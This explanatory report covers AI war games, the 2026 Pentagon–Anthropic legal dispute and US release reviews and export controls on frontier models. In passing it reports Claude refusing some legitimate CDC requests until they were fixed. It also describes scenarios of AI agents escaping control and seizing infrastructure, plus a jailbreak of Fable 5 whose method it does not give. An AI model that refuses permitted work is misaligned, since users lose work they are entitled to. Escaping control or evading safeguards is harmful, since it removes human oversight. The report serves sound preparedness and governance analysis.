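*AI 2027* bases its story partly on tabletop exercises. Other groups have run such games often enough to report what players usually do when a government has to decide how far to take control of AI.

### How a game runs

Intelligence Rising is a useful example because its designers have described the rules in detail. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried it as unstructured role play and turned it into a tabletop game in 2019. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

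A game usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team has a budget, a capacity for AI research, and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power. A facilitator acts as referee. Each turn covers two years:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
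2. Each team picks two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides which AI research to fund. Because of the limit of two, a government that spends an action on winning the next election has less attention left for AI.
3. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep a choice secret from everyone except the facilitator.
4. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices at once, using the teams' scores, dice and personal judgment.
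5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any problems that new AI products have caused, and adjusts a score for global stability. It starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Suppose Microsoft signs a treaty against further advances in AI but secretly continues its research. In the same turn, the Chinese team successfully hacks Microsoft in secret. The Chinese team now knows that Microsoft has broken the treaty, while the American government still relies on it.

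Games build toward what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. Several teams often reach it on the final turn, and a single unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of being safe, three systems would all be safe only 34 percent of the time.

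Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events after each of these 43 games, but they did so for only 17. For the paper, the three facilitators each listed the patterns they had noticed, using their own forms as a reminder. A colleague who had not run the games then helped them group the lists. The paper therefore reports most findings as happening "often" or "in most games", without counts.

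### What the players did

The companies almost always raced each other when all research was public. Company players told both governments how important safety was, then tended to neglect it until the last turns. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. This is surprising because at least 39 of the 43 groups included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. But a disaster in a game doesn't harm the players, and they may want to see how the story ends.

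Secrecy was just as common. In most games, teams used underhanded tactics in private and condemned them in public. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most frequent events, and it surprised players who had neglected security. American companies hid what they were doing from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Facilitators made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification.

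Governments mostly acted late. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were about to automate much of the workforce. Early in the game, governments backed companies, funded them or bought from them. In the middle, they set up joint organizations, and toward the end they often tried to take more control. The Chinese team could nationalize Tencent fairly easily. The American team more often formed a public-private partnership, in which the company usually kept the final decision on deployment and the state protected it with military force. In such a partnership, safety staff who advised their company's release committee would still be advising the people who decide on deployment.

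Races often ended in conflict. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the leader, as Katzke and Futerman fear would happen in reality. Better endings usually came from early cooperation between the two governments or from a pause before AI reached human level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalization combined with an international agreement gave the best chance of a good outcome, but this combination occurred in only a few games. They advise governments to prepare the legal options for nationalization early, with ample safeguards, so that nobody has to improvise them in a crisis.

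### How the rules shape the results

Some of these results follow partly from the rules. The designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead and cause new problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they actually expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously. Government players could still have acted early, so the fact that they seldom did is informative, but the game can't show how far behind a real government would fall.

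The rules also made nationalization harder for the American team. The team might have to pass a dice check representing opposition in Congress, or win a contest of influence representing a lawsuit by the company. Cheng and Katzke expect similar obstacles in reality. But because these obstacles were written into the rules, the game can't confirm that they would stop a president.

Players acting for the United States very rarely used the Defense Production Act. The designers attribute this to the wealth and influence that companies gain late in the game. They also say the act effectively lets agencies nationalize a company, which overstates the current law because it no longer includes a power of seizure. A facilitator who accepted the designers' description would give the president too much power whenever a player invoked the act.

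The game's choice of companies may also make American nationalization look harder than it is. The game features giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but its designers acknowledge that smaller companies have built many of the best models. Those smaller companies would be easier to take over.

Who plays also affects the results. Nearly half of the games took place in the United Kingdom, and most players came from Europe or North America. The designers report that China behaved more consistently than the United States in the games and took safety at least as seriously, but this reflects how mostly Western players imagine Chinese leaders. They also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and agreements, though even American players were bad at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

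### A desk test of federal readiness

Researchers can also test a government's readiness without players. *AI Emergency Preparedness* did this for the US federal government in July 2024. For each of three threats, it described a plausible scenario, listed the ways officials could detect and respond to it, and looked for gaps. The threats were an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor who steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

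In the first scenario, a new model makes AI research at one company about ten times faster. Tests suggest it may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure systems. The company uses it anyway because it fears a less careful competitor will build something similar. Some worried employees could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper therefore recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency. Its nine other recommendations include regular government interviews with company employees, resident inspectors, an AI emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

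The same people invented the emergencies and judged the response, so the paper can't show how officials would behave under pressure. It is most useful as a checklist, and some items have changed since 2024. The repeal of Biden's order on AI safety tests removed one source of warnings, and Amazon's reported warning about an Anthropic model in June 2026 suggests that officials still depend on companies to alert them. Many officials have now taken part in drills, but a research organization runs them.

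### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's "Day After" games are simpler than Intelligence Rising. They last two hours and need no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss options and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players can't prevent the second one by making good decisions in the first. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about and what they wished they had.

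*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

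In the first turn, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move on Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so players also looked for actions that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

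They found that they lacked:

- a quick way to identify the attacker and tell whether the attack was deliberate;
- experts who could rapidly analyze an unfamiliar AI model;
- the ability to shut down particular robots, vehicles or control systems without shutting down all of them;
- backups for essential services, and communications that the AI agents couldn't have compromised;
- a channel for discussing rogue AI with China, set up before the crisis;
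- a detailed response plan.

Many players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need to partner with AI developers to analyze a model quickly. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that the government gain access to more AI expertise, which would make it less dependent on the companies it may have to investigate.

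A second RAND scenario deals more directly with state control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs that begin with news of a $200 billion Chinese program to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

Players often favored investment and looser energy regulations, and they suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. This would support the companies, though it could also give officials some leverage over them. The players couldn't tell whether the technical claims were true or whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter Chinese progress, while those more worried about safety were willing to give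 up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to act faster than normal government procedures allow.

This suggests that trustworthy capability tests could affect how strongly a government responds. If officials can't check a company's claim that it has built AGI, their response will depend on which of their advisers they believe.

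### Exercises in 2026

RAND has continued the series and says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten of them, with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Restrictions would give the government more power over AI companies, while focusing on likely misusers could leave the companies largely alone. Players most wanted better monitoring for new diseases, which the government could build without controlling AI developers.

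*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) found that governments in the simulated crisis had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The paper suggests using public funding and purchasing to obtain more information. A government that wants test results in an emergency should therefore secure the right to them beforehand, when it signs a contract with the developer.

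### The Canadian exercise

Most countries have no frontier developer to nationalize, so their governments face different choices. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, received a background paper in advance and considered five scenarios for 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built these scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three variables: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

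| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defenses |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but below AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to prevent conflict |
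| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Worldwide tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

The main recommendation is that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence to arrive within five years, even if they doubt it will. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend that nobody develop either until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Canada can't ensure this alone, because the companies most likely to build such systems are under American or Chinese jurisdiction. But it can protect its own networks, restrict access to equipment for making biological agents, and decide where it doesn't want AI to replace human judgment.

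If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. For Canada, that could mean funding research on verification, or working with scientists to define which systems no one should build without permission. The United States and China might ignore the result, but the European exercises suggest that starting this work after a crisis had begun would be too late.

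The workshop's variables do not include who owns or directs the AI companies. In the Hyperpower scenario, the single superintelligence could belong to a private company or to the US government. Canadian officials would need a different plan for each, since a company might sell them access while a government might keep the system for its own military.

### Gaps and probabilities

Games with so few runs are weak evidence of what officials will probably do. Smith and colleagues often report that participants in all four exercises wanted a particular capability. Even if only three-quarters of such groups would want it, there would be a 32 percent chance that all four did. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of them were in the same session. In another session, nine of the 12 participants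 were junior analysts.

Intelligence Rising has a larger sample, and no team delayed deployment in its 43 games. If the games had been independent and each had offered the choice, this would suggest that players like these delay deployment less than about 7 percent of the time. But the games weren't independent, because the same three facilitators ran them all and shared lessons with each other. Players also don't have to fear lawsuits, employees and perhaps prison, as a real chief executive would.

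Rich Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness." This is a good defense of findings about gaps in preparation, such as a missing legal power or an unwritten plan. If players want to call Beijing about a rogue AI system and discover that nobody has arranged a channel, a single game is enough to raise the problem, and an official can then check whether the channel exists. It doesn't matter much whether the players were typical or played their roles well. The defense doesn't cover a claim that governments usually take control late, which depends on how often realistic players do so under realistic rules.

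The lists of gaps still need checking. Players who don't work in government may ask for something that already exists in secret. They also don't have to pay for what they request or deal with its side effects. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, participants raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many products, since an attacker or an abusive government could use the switches too. RAND plans to give players some of the missing capabilities in later runs, such as rapid identification of the attacker. If players handle the crisis no better with these capabilities, the government may be better off spending its money on something else.

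A game can also reveal only the gaps that are relevant to its scenario. RAND deliberately emphasized loss of control in Robot Insurgency, so the players looked for ways to identify and stop a rogue system. If the president had instead ordered a company to remove its model's safeguards, the players would have needed to know whether the company could refuse and which court could hear the case.

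## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. One prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and the other prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic had to decide whether to comply, a choice that RAND's players never faced, and it refused. Within days, the government had banned its products and labeled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached different results on that label.

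### From contract talks to a ban

The fullest public record is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly agreed on. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's usage policy had always contained the two limits, and officials hadn't treated them as a danger. They gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

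The dispute began that fall, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that required similar wording in every Pentagon AI contract. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, the strategy also described moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

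| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses, and threatens a supply-chain risk designation or a compulsory order | Procurement law for the designation, the Defense Production Act for the order |
| February 27 | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | His post names no statute |
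| February 27 | Hegseth forbids military contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic | None, as government lawyers later conceded |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, twice | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days | The designations |

Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea of a compulsory order. It was still pursuing a deal. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote a memo on March 2 calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that they were "very close" to an agreement.

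### What each side said it was defending

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each limit. It believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the company maintained that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose.

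The Pentagon was defending its authority to decide how to fight. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If a swarm of drones were approaching a ship and only an autonomous weapon could react fast enough, an officer wouldn't have time to call the company.

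Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over its lawful military uses.

The two sides partly disagreed about who should fill gaps in the law. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law is out of date, "all lawful uses" offers less protection than it seems to. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress, rather than a software supplier, should fix the law, but neither answer protects anyone until Congress acts.

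### What a supply-chain risk designation does

A supply-chain risk designation excludes a supplier from certain government purchases because its products could compromise the systems that use them. Congress passed what is now § 3252 after concerns in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military equipment. It covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines the risk more broadly. Under either law, Hegseth had to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

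The exclusion also restricts other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that a contractor may not use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A shipbuilder couldn't use Claude to write software for a navy destroyer, but could still use it to design a ferry. It is less clear whether the shipbuilder could use a payroll program that contains Claude and covers workers on both ships, so some contractors may remove Claude everywhere to be safe.

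Hegseth's February 27 announcement went much further because it would have barred the shipbuilder from using Claude for the ferry too. Anthropic feared that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

### Could the Defense Production Act have forced the change?

A compulsory order under the Defense Production Act does nearly the opposite of a designation. A designated company loses government business but may sell to everyone else, so it can survive if it has enough other customers. Under Title I of the act, a company must put a valid government order ahead of its other orders, and willful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison.

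It is unclear whether an order to drop the two limits would have been valid. The government's best argument is that it was asking for very little. Title I covers services as well as goods, and the Pentagon was already using Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and couldn't see how the military used Claude, so the limits existed only in the usage policy. The government could therefore argue that it was ordering the same software without the seller's private conditions. If sellers could attach any condition, a steel company could defeat a priority order by selling its steel on the condition that it not be used in warships.

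Anthropic could answer that the act lets the government have its orders filled first, but doesn't let it dictate the terms of the contract. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders allow a supplier to reject one if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. The two limits had applied to the Pentagon from the start, so Anthropic could call them regular terms. The government would probably reply that the rule is about matters such as price and payment. No court has had to choose between these readings, so it is hard to say which one a court would prefer.

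An order to change Claude's training would be harder to defend. Anthropic can't update a model like ordinary software, so it would have to train a replacement that would do what the old model wouldn't. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply. Joel Dodge told AP that no government had used the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe, and his point applies most directly to this kind of order. In 2020, Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it didn't normally sell, but the company was already preparing to make them.

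The government's one good reply is that Anthropic already made special models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, so another version might count as a custom order for an existing product. Anthropic could then argue that deciding what a model will and won't say is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment, though that argument is also untested. Overall, the government would have a reasonable case for changing the terms and a weak one for changing the training.

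The threat could still have worked, because a company that can't withstand a year of uncertainty might obey an order that a court would eventually strike down.

### Why one designation fell and the other survived

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. One challenged the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because such challenges go straight to that court. The other, before Judge Lin in California, challenged the § 3252 designation and the two announcements of February 27. Lin suspended all three on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon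 could therefore keep removing Claude while both cases continued.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government had also abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access, change or disable it.

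Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, three days before Hegseth called it a danger. Lin took this as further evidence of a pretext. The two positions are less contradictory than she suggests, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that depends on it alone. The "very close" email is stronger evidence.

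The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1 on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He found no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that only its actions mattered.

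Such refusals can get in the way of government work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin saw no malice in the episode, which helped Anthropic under § 3252 but wouldn't help it under the majority's reading of § 4713.

The judges also differed over how much it should reassure the Pentagon that installed models don't change. At the hearing in May, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the military would need a new and quite different model within three months. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. That answer depends on the tests being able to detect a hidden restriction. The government offered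 her no evidence that they would miss one, but testers can't try every situation that might arise in a war.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions to different orders and neither court has to follow the other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about bad motive. The § 3252 designation is therefore void, but the § 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. The rest of the federal government may use Anthropic's products.

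The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic's contract position alone would not have led to the punishment, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute was the cause, not the company's speech. The majority noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. The courts may have differed partly because only Lin had to rule on the ban at agencies with no military role and the attempt to cut off the company's private customers. A refusal to accept contract terms could plausibly lead the Pentagon to drop a supplier, but it doesn't easily explain those broader measures.

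Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. She warned that the majority's reading would let officials designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions they dislike. National Law Review adds that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay could also be designated.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its active judges. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues, among other things, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process. Lin had relied on one of those decisions, issued in August 2026, which required officials to warn a company before listing it as a Chinese military company unless they could show a particular need for speed.

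The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). However, three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rehear very few of the cases that reach them. The request was still pending in late November.

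### How other developers responded

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't judge the safeguards without seeing how they work in practice.

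Many people in the industry took Anthropic's side in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and TechNet and three other technology trade associations also filed one. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Trade associations there described canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that their members could be next. Even contractors who didn't care about the two limits had a commercial reason to object, because any of them might disagree with the Pentagon about a contract.

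This support didn't give Anthropic much bargaining power, since the Pentagon could still buy from its competitors. If four suitable suppliers each had a 50 percent chance of refusing a particular use (an invented number) and decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse is about 6 percent. One company's refusal keeps its own model out of a surveillance program, but preventing the program itself would require changing the law or getting the suppliers to agree on a common limit.

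### Planning for a customer with coercive powers

The government acted as a customer that could also shut Anthropic out of other companies' defense work, and it used that power to attack two of Anthropic's safety commitments. It didn't ask for shares or a board seat. A safety team watching only for nationalization or a licensing law would have missed this. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use, and a reported list of "national champions" includes Anthropic.

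A safety limit that exists only in a contract depends on the customer keeping its word, because the developer may have no way to see how the customer uses the model. Training the limit into the model removes that dependence, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can make the developer a supply-chain risk. A team that trains models for the military should therefore list the tasks a model will refuse, let the customer test those refusals, and get the list into the contract. The court's majority worried about refusals of tasks that the Pentagon considered "contractually authorized", so a refusal that the Pentagon had accepted in writing would be harder to call manipulation.

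A company also has to make these choices before a crisis. Anthropic had three days to answer the ultimatum, and the D.C. Circuit ruled seven months later. The 180-day period for removing Claude from Pentagon systems ended around September 1, more than three weeks before the ruling. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the Pentagon may already have rebuilt its systems around a competitor's model.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that investors had come to value the company at more than $900 billion. A startup that earned half its revenue from defense contracts would probably have given in, and the public might never have heard about it. Safety staff at such a startup would need to know beforehand which limits the company would keep even if it lost the contract, because they would be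 designing the model around those limits.

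## Release reviews, voluntary audits and equity stakes, June to December 2026

The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic concerned model use by the military and its contractors. In June 2026, the Trump administration began to influence which models anyone could use. By December it had also agreed on voluntary audits with six companies, and Trump had talked about the government taking shares in some of them.

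### Early access by invitation

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. The immediate concern was Mythos, which Anthropic had held back because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. The order allows the government 30 days with a model. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, the original draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted no more than 14. The White House had pulled back from signing in May, reportedly after Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned him that the order would slow innovation.

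Press reports described the 30 days as a period before general release. The order itself, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a longer sequence:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
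2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners may have exclusive access to the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

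Every step is optional for the developer. Section 3 of the order also rules out mandatory licensing, but only under that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The classified test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being unusually good at designing biological viruses or deceiving its testers. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this as part of a continuing shift from AI safety toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It warns that the review could also miss dangers if a major developer stays out, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short. The order provides no new money for this work.

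The NSA has a conflict of interest as a tester, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. During the 30 days, its staff would learn which flaws a model can find, and they might prefer to exploit some rather than report them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. A safety team that hands over a model for review should therefore expect some of the reviewers to use it later in their own work.

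The choice of trusted partners also gives officials some influence over companies other than AI developers, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points out. A bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can repair its systems first. If officials left a bank off the list because its chief executive had criticized the president, the bank couldn't use the order to challenge them in court, since section 5 creates no enforceable rights.

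OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous release. The Cairo Review describes the result as "state access without formal state control".

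### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

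The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason to stay quiet. That makes its warning more credible, but it doesn't show how serious the weakness was.

Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, says that the demonstration the company saw uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It adds that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

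The government and Anthropic then spent two weeks investigating, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. With Amazon's method, Fable 5 had found several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model in the comparison, even Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

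These results support Anthropic's view of the demonstration. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with the method against harder targets, where a more capable model would matter more. Anthropic responded to that worry by saying that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities.

Before the launch, U.S. government staff, the British AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The Commerce Department restricted the model anyway, three days after its release. A developer that cooperates with a review before launch therefore has no guarantee that the government won't restrict its model afterward.

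On June 26, the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before and passes them to an older model. A safety test that leads to such a filter makes the product worse for ordinary users, which Anthropic might not have accepted if the product had still been on sale.

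Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models with new security-sensitive capabilities, share jailbreaks quickly and set aside resources for joint work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Early access was voluntary under the June 2 order, but by the end of the month Anthropic had promised it while two of its best models were under a government ban.

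### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that immediately requires one company to get a license to export something. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

American export law covers both technology that leaves the country and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology to a foreigner there. Model weights probably count as technology, but Fable 5's users never received the weights, only answers to their questions from Anthropic's computers.

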